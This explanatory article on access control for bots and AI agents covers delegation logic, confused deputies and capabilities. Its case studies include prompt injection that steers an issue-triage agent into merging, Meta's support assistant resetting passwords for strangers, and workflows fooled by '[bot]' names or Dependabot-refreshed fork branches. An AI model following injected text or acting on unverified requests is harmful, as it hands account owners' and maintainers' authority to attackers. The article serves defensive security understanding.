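# Service accounts, bots and AI agents as authorised principals in software access control

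## What are service accounts and bots, and how does software decide what they may do?

Access control is the part of a computer system that decides which requests the system will carry out. In a typical textbook example, an employee logs in and asks for a file, and the system checks whether that employee may read it. But many requests come from programs running unattended. For example, a nightly job copies a database, a program on a code-hosting site merges changes that have passed their tests, and a language model sorts incoming bug reports. These programs all need permissions to do their work, and they act on requests or material that somebody else supplied.

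A *principal* is any party, human or software, that can hold permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined it as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and thus as "the unit of accountability". In their account, a principal did not have to correspond to one person. Someone with access to valuable records might use a different principal for unrelated work, so that a mistake could not affect the records, and a committee might share a principal that no member could use alone. This flexibility also allows a program to be a principal.

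### Accounts that belong to programs

A *service account* is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person and has its own credentials and permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, an application that logs in as a service account can access every resource open to that account. A program that needs one table for one minute still has all of the account's access, so whoever sets up the account in effect decides how much a fault in the program could damage.

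A *bot* is a program that acts on a platform through its own visible account, for example by commenting or merging code. A *trusted bot* is one that an organisation has given privileges or exceptions that ordinary senders lack. In a March security roadmap, the code-hosting company GitHub (2026) used the similar term "trusted automation" to cover GitHub Apps (integrations with their own permissions), the AI assistant Copilot, and Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside packages a project uses.

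An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call to complete a task. An ordinary bot follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, whereas an agent's steps depend on what the model reads along the way. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. Either way it produces the report, but the second option gives the service the records, and permission to read them does not include permission to pass them on.

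Programs already hold most of the identities in large organisations. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity, though that ratio depends a good deal on what counts as an identity. The paper also reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat AI agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6% run agents on shared keys and the rest let agents inherit a person's credentials. Shared keys are a problem whatever the ratio of programs to people, because if five agents use one key, the log shows one principal and nobody can tell from it which agent acted.

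Official guidance is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST has since released a summary of the comments it received and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence").

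### The access matrix

*Authentication* establishes who is making a request, and *authorisation* decides whether the system allows it. To authenticate, a person may type a password, while a program usually presents a *token*, a piece of data that proves its identity or permissions. A valid token can prove who is making a request without showing that the request is allowed. A backup program, for example, may prove its identity and still not be allowed to delete files.

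Authorisation therefore needs a record of who may do what. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave that record the form of an access matrix. Each row stands for a party that can act (Lampson's word is "domain", a context with its own set of powers), each column for a thing that needs protection, and each cell holds the operations open to that party on that thing. A small company might have this one:

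| | Customer database | Report folder | Backup store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst (a person) | read | read, write | none |
| Reporting service account | read | write | none |
| Backup service account | read | read | write |

In a real system most cells are empty, so storing the whole matrix would waste space. Lampson described two alternatives. The system can store each column with its resource, as an *access control list*. The report folder's list would contain the analyst, the reporting account and the backup account, along with the operations each may perform. Or the system can store the matrix by row, so that each program holds its own permissions as *capabilities*. A capability is an unforgeable ticket for a particular resource, and the reporting program would hold one for reading the database and one for writing to the folder.

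With a list, the system must search for the requester's name at each access, which takes time, but the name identifies who is accountable. With tickets, the system only has to make a quick comparison. However, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, it must also prevent forgery and control how programs pass tickets around, and accountability becomes hard to establish because the check doesn't cover how a program got its ticket. They observed that most real systems use both methods, checking a list to decide who may have access and then issuing temporary tickets that the lower levels of the system accept.

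An access matrix can also change, and some of its cells control who may change it. In Lampson's scheme, a party with "owner" access to an object can add entries anywhere in that object's column. To find out whether a user could ever reach a file, one therefore has to check whether the user may read it, change the list of readers, or change who may edit that list. Likewise, a bot's permission to edit settings can matter more than all its other permissions, because the bot may be able to use it to obtain the others.

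### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles for protection systems, as warnings rather than absolute rules. Two of them recur throughout later writing on automated accounts.

*Least privilege* means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. In the matrix above, the backup account's read access to the report folder is justified only if the company backs that folder up.

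*Complete mediation* is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also concluded that designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

Both principles are harder to apply to agents. Zhou and Zhang note that the permissions an agent needs depend on the plan it picks, and that a single action may affect several other services, each of which would need its own check. Booth and colleagues list least privilege for agents with unpredictable actions as an open question.

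### How an automated workflow runs

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, shows how these parts work together. A *repository* holds a project's files and their history. The project's maintainers add workflow files to it, and each file names the events that start the workflow. An event can be a new *issue* (a bug report or request), a comment, a *pull request* (a proposed change to the code), a timer or a manual start. The event starts a run of one or more jobs, and each job carries out its steps in order on an assigned machine (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*).

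When the event occurs, GitHub records the *triggering actor*, the account whose action started the workflow. This account did not necessarily write the material the workflow processes. For example, if a workflow starts whenever someone labels an issue, and a maintainer labels an outsider's issue, the maintainer is the triggering actor even though the workflow processes the outsider's text.

GitHub records both the account that started the initial run and the account that requested a re-run. The field for the second account is, confusingly, named "triggering_actor". Before 2022, a re-run had the privileges of the account that requested it. GitHub's *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* (2022) announced that re-runs would use the initial account's privileges instead, and GitHub's *Available contexts* gives that as the current rule. A maintainer who restarts an outsider's failed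 run therefore does not give it a maintainer's privileges.

GitHub then creates a separate token for each job as it begins. The token expires when the job ends, after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines, and works only in the repository that contains the workflow. It authenticates as a GitHub App, which GitHub installs on the repository when someone enables Actions, rather than as whoever triggered the workflow. Even if an outsider opened the issue, the commands that follow arrive under the app's identity. As in the combination Saltzer and Schroeder described, settings determine what the job may do, and the token serves as a temporary ticket carrying those permissions.

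The workflow file can specify the token's permissions. If it specifies any, GitHub sets all others to no access, except for read access to metadata. According to GitHub, workflows that run on behalf of a *fork* (someone's own copy of the repository) typically cannot get write access unless an administrator allows it. Apart from two explicit "dispatch" events, most events that a job causes with its token don't start another workflow, which prevents endless loops. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists an exception for pull requests. If a job opens or updates one with its token, the resulting run waits until someone with write access approves it.

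Along with the token, the job has access to the contents of the event, including the title and body of a new issue. GitHub warns workflow authors to treat some of this content as untrusted input. The danger for an ordinary script is that the text contains code, but a language model can be manipulated with plain prose. In a prompt injection, text that a model reads as material for its task causes it to follow the text's author. For example, someone who opens an issue can word part of it as an instruction, and a model that should only classify the issue may follow that instruction.

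In June 2026 GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of central rules that apply before a workflow run begins. Previously, a workflow followed the workflow file in the commit that triggered it, so an attacker with repository access could edit the file to run malicious code. Administrators can now set *actor rules*, which list the users, roles, apps and bots that may trigger workflows, and *event rules*, which list the permitted events. Without such rules, every user with write access can trigger workflows, according to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*. People without write access can also trigger a workflow that runs when an issue is opened, because anyone may open an issue on a public project.

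### An example repository

A single imaginary repository can hold most of the difficulties that automated accounts raise. It is public, and five principals use it:

| Principal | What it does | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | A person who runs the project | Read and write code; merge changes; edit workflows, settings and other accounts' permissions |
| Outside contributor | A person with no formal role | Read code; open issues; comment; propose changes from a fork |
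| Dependency-update bot | Checks for new versions of the packages the project uses | Read code; create branches (separate lines of work); open pull requests |
| Merge bot | Adds finished changes to the main branch | Read pull requests and test results; merge |
| AI agent | Sorts new issues | Read code and issues; add labels; post comments |

The merge bot normally waits until the tests pass and a person has approved the change. The maintainer lets it skip the approval only when the dependency-update bot proposes a change that just raises a version number. This exception makes the dependency-update bot a trusted bot, although its own permissions are the same as before.

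The AI agent runs inside a workflow that starts when somebody opens an issue, and it acts with the job's token. Wang and colleagues describe a similar workflow, adapted from the repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It puts the title and body of each new issue in a prompt with the maintainers' request to choose labels, and a later job applies the labels that the model picks.

Suppose the contributor opens an issue, and the platform then receives a command to label it "urgent". The platform might check who sent the command, on whose authority, and whose text influenced it.

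The token proves that the sender is the job running the AI agent. In Lampson's example of what such proof covers, a process named 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, and the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The sender cannot forge the name because the system supplies it, but the sender supplies the other three numbers and may have copied them from anywhere.

The authority to add labels came from the maintainer, who wrote the workflow and set its permissions. But the contributor, who is not allowed to add labels, started the run. If the agent applied the label because the contributor wanted it, the agent would be what security researchers call a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its own privileges for someone who lacks them. The record names the triggering actor, but a check of the token alone would miss this.

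The command resulted from text by two people, the maintainer who asked the agent to sort issues and the contributor who wrote the issue. A system can distinguish their influence only if it keeps *provenance*, a record of where each piece of data or instruction came from. Booth and colleagues include tracking prompts and data sources among the areas their project might explore. The contributor's text can legitimately influence the agent, which could not sort the issue if it ignored that text. Zhou and Zhang explain that information can influence a decision without granting authority. GitHub's actor and event rules cannot make this distinction because they take effect before the run begins, when the model has not yet read the issue.

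## When a bot acts on someone's request, whose permissions apply?

Suppose the outside contributor opens pull request 12 on the example repository and asks the merge bot in a comment to merge it. Nobody has approved the change. The bot should wait for an approval, but a bug makes it skip that step and send the platform a merge command. Whether the change reaches the main branch now depends on whose permissions the platform checks.

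The platform could apply the bot's permissions, the contributor's, or only those that both have. It could also treat "the merge bot acting for the contributor" as a principal with its own entry in the access list.

### Four rules and one merge

On the example repository, the merge bot may read and merge, the contributor may read but not merge, and the maintainer may do both and much else. Each rule therefore gives the bot different powers, depending on who asked:

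| Rule | Contributor asks | Maintainer asks |
|---|---|---|
| The bot's own permissions | read, merge | read, merge |
| The requester's permissions | read, comment, open issues, propose changes | everything the maintainer may do |
| The overlap | read | read, merge |
| A separate entry for the pair | nothing, unless someone has written an entry | whatever the entry lists, here merge |

Only the first rule lets the contributor cause the merge. It is also the simplest to build, because the platform checks only the bot's token. GitHub's job tokens largely follow this rule. Under it, the bot's own program has to provide all the protection, and in this case the program had a fault.

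The second rule stops the contributor, but it gives the bot far too much access when the maintainer asks. The same fault that made the bot skip an approval could then make it rewrite a workflow file. Organisations often end up with this rule because they let a program log in with a person's credentials, as Otsuka and colleagues reported of some AI agents. Access lists can also lead people to share credentials. In an example from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bob can read Alice's file and wants to give Carol the same access. Only Alice can edit the list, so if she is away, Bob will probably give Carol his password.

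Sharing a login in this way is *impersonation*, because the receiving system cannot distinguish the two parties. In *delegation*, one party gives another some of its authority, and the record shows who granted it and who acts.

The overlap rule is the usual starting point for delegated permissions. If P(x) stands for the set of things x may do, a bot acting for a requester may do

P(bot) ∩ P(requester)

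and nothing else. Longer chains work the same way. If the contributor gets the AI agent to ask the merge bot for a merge, the platform intersects three sets, and what remains is permission to read. Adding another program to the chain can shrink the result but never enlarge it, so an outsider gains nothing by going through more bots.

The rule can also be too strict. The AI agent may read, add labels and post comments, but the contributor may not add labels. If the contributor counts as the requester whenever one of their issues starts a run, the agent cannot add labels either, so it cannot do its job. If the maintainer who wrote the workflow counts as the requester, the agent can add labels, but the contributor's text could influence which ones it chooses. The permissions alone don't show who the requester is, so the platform has to decide that before it can compute the overlap.

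A pair entry avoids this problem. The maintainer can write "AI agent for contributor: add labels" and leave "merge bot for contributor" off the list. The contributor still cannot add labels directly, but can have them added through a program meant for that purpose. But somebody has to write and maintain an entry for each combination, or at least for each combination of groups.

### Hardy's compiler

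The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts the incident about eleven years after it happened, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Staff then changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

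SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. The operating system had checked the compiler's permission to write to BILL, when it should have checked the user's.

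Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but that directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever another appeared. The code for debugging output was correct until staff granted the license, and they could have noticed the problem only by examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

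Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its license. It was supposed to use the license for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler, Hardy wrote, "had no way of expressing these intents".

None of the first three rules would have worked for the compiler as a whole. Its own permissions exposed BILL. The user's permissions would have protected BILL but stopped the compiler from writing its statistics when an ordinary user ran it, and the overlap would have failed for the same reason. Within a single run, the compiler needed its own permissions for some writes and the user's for others.

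Tymshare's first fix was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing one of its two authorities before making a request. A request to open BILL under the user's authority then correctly failed. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of permission besides access to files. The rules for opening a file had also been growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

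*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) generalises from the story by defining a deputy as any program that must manage authority from multiple sources. A deputy is confused when someone manipulates it into using that authority inappropriately. By this definition, the merge bot is a deputy once it takes requests from more than one person.

### A logic for acting on someone's behalf

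To give a pair its own permissions, a system needs a precise way to establish that a request comes from the pair. Lampson, whose access matrix dates from 1971, later worked on this with colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, describe a logic and a working system based on it, and Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, develop the mathematics. The notation has a few basic parts:

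- **A says s.** Here s is a statement or a command, such as "merge pull request 12". The system may proceed as though A had uttered s, even if A is absent.
- **A ⇒ B**, read "A speaks for B". If A says something, the system may conclude that B says it too. A cryptographic key speaks for its owner, for example.
- **A ∧ B.** This compound principal says s when A and B both say it.
- **B|A**, read "B quoting A". "B|A says s" means the same as "B says that A says s". It is no proof that A said anything, since B could be mistaken or lying.
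- **B for A.** This is B acting for A with authority that A has delegated to it.

The arrow runs from the stronger principal to the weaker one. If A ⇒ B, then A can get anything that B can get.

New "speaks for" facts come from a *handoff*. If A says that B speaks for A, the system accepts this as true. B can then impersonate A, because every later statement by B counts as A's. Lampson and colleagues therefore advise handing off an authority only to a recipient that one trusts with it as much as oneself. They adopt the handoff as a general axiom for simplicity, but note that it is too powerful when A is a group. Abadi and colleagues leave it out of their general axioms because any member of a group could use it to add new members.

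Delegation is weaker than a handoff and needs the consent of both sides. The central axiom is

(A ∧ B|A) ⇒ B for A

If A makes a statement and B makes the same statement quoting A, then the principal "B for A" makes it too. To delegate, A says that B, when quoting A, speaks for "B for A". B accepts by repeating that statement, quoting A. Lampson and colleagues require this explicit acceptance because B is adding its own authority to A's and should not do so by accident.

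The whole derivation for one merge is as follows. Let M be the maintainer, B the merge bot, and Km and Kb their keys.

1. Km ⇒ M and Kb ⇒ B. The platform knows whose keys these are.
2. M says (B|M ⇒ B for M). The maintainer signed this delegation with Km, which speaks for M.
3. B|M says (B|M ⇒ B for M). The bot signed its acceptance with Kb, quoting the maintainer.
4. (M ∧ B|M) says (B|M ⇒ B for M). This combines steps 2 and 3.
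5. (M ∧ B|M) ⇒ B for M. This is the axiom above.
6. B|M ⇒ B for M. By step 5, the principal in step 4 already speaks for "B for M", so it may hand that right on.
7. B|M says "merge pull request 12". The bot signed "M says merge pull request 12" with Kb.
8. (B for M) says "merge pull request 12". This follows from steps 6 and 7.
9. The access list for merging contains "B for M", so the platform merges the change.

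The list doesn't need separate entries for the maintainer (M) and the bot (B). The platform cannot infer a request from "B for M" from a request by M alone or by B alone. "B for M" is worth listing as a principal with its own permissions because, if it is the only entry, the bot cannot merge on its own initiative and the maintainer cannot merge without the bot, short of editing the list. Every merge therefore goes through the bot's tests.

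A machine acting for a person can also have fewer or more permissions than that person. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, a file server blocks a workstation known to be malicious from reading a user's files, even though the user has logged in there. In another, a user may run certain files but not read them, and the server lets a trusted machine read them for that user because the machine is expected to run them without displaying them. The overlap rule, which grants only the permissions that both hold, would give the first workstation any access it shared with the user, and would stop the second machine from reading the files it needs to run. Abadi and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a delegation is a matter of policy and depends on what people put in the access lists.

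The contributor, C, can also delegate to the bot, because anyone can sign such a statement. The platform would then conclude that "B for C" says to merge pull request 12. It would refuse, because it would find no entry for "B for C" and could not conclude that C speaks for M.

That refusal depends on the bot quoting the right person. In this notation, a confused deputy is a bot that says "merge" in its own name when it should have said "C says merge". If the access list contains B alone, the platform grants "merge" and refuses "C says merge". A faulty bot could also attribute the contributor's request to the maintainer, and the request would succeed if the maintainer's delegation were on file. Lampson and colleagues limit the damage by having delegations expire, typically after 30 minutes, so that the bot must ask for a new one.

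Without the maintainer's signed delegation, the platform would have only the bot's claim that the maintainer made the request (step 7). An access list can also grant access on that basis, by listing B|M, but Abadi and colleagues do not consider this satisfactory in general.

The maintainer may not want to delegate everything. In both papers, a principal can take on a *role* with less power and delegate from that role, so that the bot becomes "B for (M as reviewer)". Narrowing a grant this way is called *attenuation*. *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains* (Howell and Kotz) later extended the logic so that a delegation can itself be restricted.

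Abadi and colleagues found that a fairly general version of the access decision takes exponential time, so they restrict what an access list may contain. A program can then match a request to an entry by checking that the bot in the request speaks for the bot in the entry, and the person in the request for the person in the entry. An entry for "merge bots for maintainers" therefore covers any merge bot acting for any maintainer. Each approval also comes with a proof, which the system can log as a complete record of why it granted access.

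### Ambient authority and the capability remedy

Miller and colleagues use the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to enter. In Unix, for example, a program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the system permits or refuses the request according to the account the program runs under. Hardy's compiler had ambient authority over SYSX, so a stranger could make the compiler use that authority just by supplying a file name.

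In the compiler's request, the user supplied the file name, the license supplied the permission, and the operating system combined them. A capability keeps them together from the start because it both identifies a resource and permits its use. Hardy had thought capabilities "neat and tidy", but after the incident he became convinced that they were necessary.

Hardy's remedy replaces the compiler's license with a capability for STAT. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler writes the statistics with its own capability and the debugging output with the user's. A user who knows the name BILL but has no capability for that file can't make the compiler write debugging output to it.

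The merge bot could work similarly. It would have standing permission only to read pull requests and test results. The maintainer's approval of pull request 12 would give it a capability to merge the current version of that pull request. The contributor could still comment to ask for a merge of pull request 13, but the comment would carry no capability, so the bot could not merge the pull request even with the fault that made it skip its approval check. This works only if the bot has no general permission to merge, because the same fault could otherwise lead it to use that permission on pull request 13.

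Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities are more than the access matrix stored by row. If the system automatically searched a program's row for a permission that fits each request, the program's authority would still be ambient. Capabilities protect the deputy because each request specifies the permission it relies on. A GitHub job's token gives only limited protection because one token covers everything the job may do in the repository, so a command to add a label and a command to post a comment present the same token.

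A request can also specify its authority in a system built on access lists. In the system of Lampson and colleagues, a process can hold several authorities and specifies which one each message uses. They describe a variant in which the process automatically sends one authority with every message as less flexible and less explicit. In Miller and colleagues' terms, that variant would bring back ambient authority. Hardy wanted to go further and make capabilities the foundation of the whole system, because some systems that had added them to older mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained.

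Miller and colleagues use a design from 1974 to show that a capability can be revoked after a program has received it, contrary to a common complaint. The maintainer gives the bot a capability for a small forwarding program, which passes requests on to the repository, and keeps a second capability that switches the forwarder off. Once the forwarder is off, the bot still holds its capability but can't use it to reach the repository. Any program the bot shared the capability with loses access too.

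### When an AI agent chooses the wrong capability

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security company's blog post, predicts that AI agents will multiply "confusable deputies at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the remedy. But an agent decides what to do partly from the text it reads, so the text can influence which capability it chooses. The programmers of Hardy's compiler, by contrast, knew which authority each write should use and lacked only a way to specify it in the request.

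Suppose the maintainer asks the AI agent to tidy up the repository and gives it one capability to label issue 40 and another to merge pull request 12. The contributor has written issue 40 so that the agent takes part of it as an instruction to merge, and the agent presents its capability for pull request 12. The capability is genuine, the maintainer granted it, and the request specifies exactly the permission it uses. The request would pass every check that Hardy or Miller and colleagues propose.

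The logic of "says" and "speaks for" would not detect this either. The agent would sign the command as "the agent for the maintainer", and the maintainer did delegate to it. Lampson and colleagues mention information flow, the study of how data from one place affects another, as an alternative model but do not consider it. Their logic establishes who made a request, but not whose text led to it.

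Capabilities still limit the damage from a wrong choice. The contributor's text can only make the agent misuse capabilities it holds, so the agent might merge pull request 12 too early, but it cannot merge pull request 13 or edit a workflow. The maintainer can limit the damage further by splitting the task between two runs of the agent. The first reads issue 40 and holds only the capability to label it, and the second handles the merge and never sees the issue. Miller and colleagues observe that capability systems treat each running instance of a program as a separate subject, while access-list systems in practice give all of a user's programs the same account. Ordinary code, written in advance, then decides which run gets which capability, which restores the condition that Hardy's remedy relied on.

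But some tasks can't be split like this. An agent that decides whether to merge an outsider's proposed change must both read the change and have the power to merge it. The objection still holds for such tasks, and capabilities only reduce the number of things that can go wrong.

### Meta's account-support assistant

In June 2026 Meta confirmed that attackers had used its AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* links the hackers' claims to takeovers of several prominent accounts at about the same time, including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Meta put the number of potentially compromised accounts at 20,225, according to Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026). Tech Times reports that email verification was missing for six weeks, while *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts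 were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) describes abuse lasting months.

Meta's AI assistant could start a password reset, which ordinary users can do only for their own accounts. Schneier on Security's *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot* (2026) reproduces a description of a video in which the assistant sends a verification code to an email address the requester has just supplied. When the requester returns the code, the assistant offers a password reset. Returning the code showed only that the requester could read mail at the new address, not that they owned the Instagram account. Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, also reports a failure in email verification during the reset.

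This is the same problem as Hardy's compiler, with an email address in place of the file name. The request succeeded under the first rule because the assistant's own permissions covered the account. Checking the requester's permissions, or their overlap with the assistant's, would have blocked it because a stranger has no permissions over someone else's account. Requiring a pair entry for "support assistant for account owner" would also have blocked it, since the owner had delegated nothing.

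Account recovery makes these rules harder to apply, though, because it exists for owners who cannot log in, and at the start of the conversation a locked-out owner looks the same as a stranger. To tell them apart, Lampson and colleagues say that a system should believe a channel speaks for a person only if that person, or someone who already speaks for them, has told it so. An address that the owner registered earlier meets that test, but the new address did not, because only the person who typed it in had vouched for it.

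The system should therefore have sent the code to an address already on file, or required other evidence from the owner, before letting the assistant reset the password. Ordinary code in the reset tool could enforce this, and then nothing typed into the chat would change the outcome.

Two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, seems to have had that effect, because the assistant could send a reset to the wrong person but could not supply the owner's second factor. According to an early Engadget report, *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, attackers requested resets even on accounts that used two-factor login. Whittaker, who saw Meta's breach notice, says the flaw let attackers reset passwords on accounts without it.

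## Is it enough to check that a command came from a trusted bot?

No, because the rules for combining a bot's permissions with a requester's all depend on identifying both, and a check for a trusted bot often doesn't do that. The check may accept a bot that nobody on the project chose to trust. It may correctly identify a trusted bot that is carrying someone else's change. Or the workflow may check the sender of one event and then use material that a different event let in. Researchers have found all three mistakes in GitHub workflows, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

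### An account name ending in "[bot]"

Claude Code Action is a program from the AI company Anthropic that runs its coding agent, Claude Code, inside GitHub workflows. Maintainers use it to review changes, sort issues and write code. By default its GitHub App can read and write a repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files, so Anthropic intended to let only people with write access start the action.

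RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, printed the function that enforced this rule. It went through the following steps:

1. If the name of the triggering account ends in "[bot]", accept it.
2. Otherwise, look up the account's permission on the repository, and accept it if the permission is "write" or "admin".
3. Refuse everyone else.

GitHub puts "[bot]" at the end of an app's account name, so the ending shows that the account belongs to an app. The function also relied on the assumption that an administrator had installed the app on the repository and therefore trusted it. But anyone can register a GitHub App, and an app can open issues and pull requests on any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. In the example repository, the outside contributor would fail step 2 under their own name, but an app they registered would pass step 1 and never reach step 2.

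GitHub had authenticated the account correctly, but the function wrongly treated membership of a category as a permission. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, it in effect derived "C speaks for the project" from "C is an app". The programmers may have skipped the collaborator lookup for apps because apps get their permissions through installation, but they did not replace it with another check.

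The action has two modes. In tag mode it responds when someone mentions Claude in an issue or comment, and in agent mode it carries out a prompt from the workflow file. Only tag mode had a second check, which looked up whether the account's type on GitHub was "User", meaning a person. Anthropic's own repository for the action contained an agent-mode workflow, so according to RyotaK, an attacker could have altered the action itself and reached every project that runs it.

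RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw on 12 January 2026. On 15 January (16 January in RyotaK's timeline), Anthropic merged a fix that added tag mode's check to agent mode. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), though that score also covers a separate misconfiguration in an example workflow.

The comment above the new check describes its purpose as "prevents bot-triggered loops". The pull request, *fix: add checkHumanActor to agent mode* (2026), gives the same reason. Changes to pull requests had been setting off one Claude run after another, so fast that users were getting banned. The pull request does not mention RyotaK's report. Anthropic may have kept the security reason quiet until people had updated, which is common practice, or the fix for loops may have closed the hole by coincidence. Either way, the comment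 omits the check's security role, so a developer who later prevents loops in some other way could delete the check as redundant and reopen the hole.

Users were unlikely to notice the problem from the documentation. A November 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Security* page already stated that apps and bots could not trigger the action by default, about two months before agent mode enforced this. Some projects had come to depend on the missing check. The fix broke AI code review for developers who test Linux kernel patches, because a bot had been starting it. One of them wrote that they had "unknowingly relied on the bug". The developers repaired the workflow by listing the bots they wanted to allow.

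In an older case, PyPI (2021), the main public index of Python packages, relied on a still weaker sign of identity. Its workflow for combining Dependabot's pull requests into one selected them by testing whether the branch name began with "dependabot", but anyone can give a branch in their own fork such a name. The workflow also inserted the name into a command without escaping it, so a malicious name could have run code and exposed a token with write access to PyPI's source repository.

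RyotaK reported that flaw too, and PyPI fixed it the same day by checking the username of the pull request's creator instead. Its administrators then checked whether anyone had exploited it in the nine months since they added the workflow. They found 2,874 pull requests from branches with the prefix, and Dependabot's accounts had created all but two. An administrator had created one. The other came from an unfamiliar user, but it had no malicious name and had never entered the workflow.

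Claude Code Action used better evidence than PyPI had, because GitHub controls the "[bot]" ending, whereas the sender chooses the branch name. But the ending only shows that an account is a bot, not that the bot can be trusted.

### Dependabot as the latest account to act

Many real projects exempt Dependabot just as the example repository exempts its dependency-update bot, because approving each change by hand is tedious. Before merging a change, their workflows need to check that Dependabot made it. A common check was whether Dependabot was the triggering actor.

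For a pull request, the triggering actor is the account that caused the latest event. At first, this is the account that opened the pull request. Each later update is a new event with its own triggering actor.

Anyone can also switch on Dependabot in their own fork of a project, where it takes requests from the fork's owner. A branch that it creates there starts from the owner's version of the code, so it contains whatever the owner has added along with Dependabot's version change. If the owner opens a pull request from this branch to the original project, the owner is the triggering actor and the test blocks the merge. If the owner later asks Dependabot to refresh the branch, the pull request changes too, and the triggering actor is now Dependabot.

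Suppose the contributor has done this with the example repository. The platform could then answer several questions about the pull request:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who opened the pull request? | The contributor |
| Whose action caused the latest event? | The dependency-update bot |
| Whose code does it contain? | The contributor's and the bot's |
| Who controls the repository that holds the branch? | The contributor |

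The workflow's check answered the second question, but it needed to answer the third. Nobody forged anything, and the bot did only what the owner of a fork is allowed to ask it to do.

Vincent (2024) described the technique in *GitHub Actions exploitation*, written for the security company Synacktiv. He found that it applied to Spring Security, a Java project, and to tRPC, whose workflow trusted Dependabot and a similar bot called Renovate. Spring Security's workflow gave its job every write permission available. Vincent reproduced the problem on a copy of Spring Security, where a file from an outside account ended up on the main branch. Both projects fixed their workflows, as did the related project Spring Session.

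Vincent could not exploit workflows that checked who had opened the pull request. A scanner had flagged one such workflow, in the package manager Homebrew, for fetching outsiders' code with high privileges, but Vincent knew of no way to make Dependabot open a pull request in a repository that the attacker does not control. Many other projects had the weak check of the triggering actor but were safe because they also used "fetch-metadata", a ready-made component that checks the pull request's author.

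BoostSecurity's *Weaponizing Dependabot* reports that attackers used this pattern against Kong's Ingress Controller in December 2024. It also warns that the same mistake is possible with any other public app that outsiders can prompt to act and that a workflow trusts by name. SonarSource, which makes code-analysis tools, now has a rule that flags such checks.

In these attacks, the term "confused deputy" fits the merging workflow better than Dependabot, although BoostSecurity applies it to Dependabot. Dependabot updated a branch for someone who was entitled to have it updated. The workflow then wrongly treated Dependabot as the source of the change, and used its own permission to merge on behalf of someone who wasn't allowed to.

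The pattern was still in use in 2026. In *First Week, First Hack*, de La Brosse (2026) found it in @img/colour, a JavaScript package with more than 40 million downloads a week. The workflow checked whether the triggering actor was Dependabot, then built and tested the pull request's code while holding a token that could write to the repository. The pull request could change the tests, so an outsider who got past the identity check could run their own code and take the token.

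The maintainer patched the workflow within two days by switching its GitHub trigger from "pull_request_target" to "pull_request", leaving the identity test unchanged. The old trigger let the workflow use the original repository's secrets and write permissions even when a change came from a stranger's fork, whereas the new one runs such a change without them. An outsider can still make the workflow misidentify who is acting, but gains much less from doing so.

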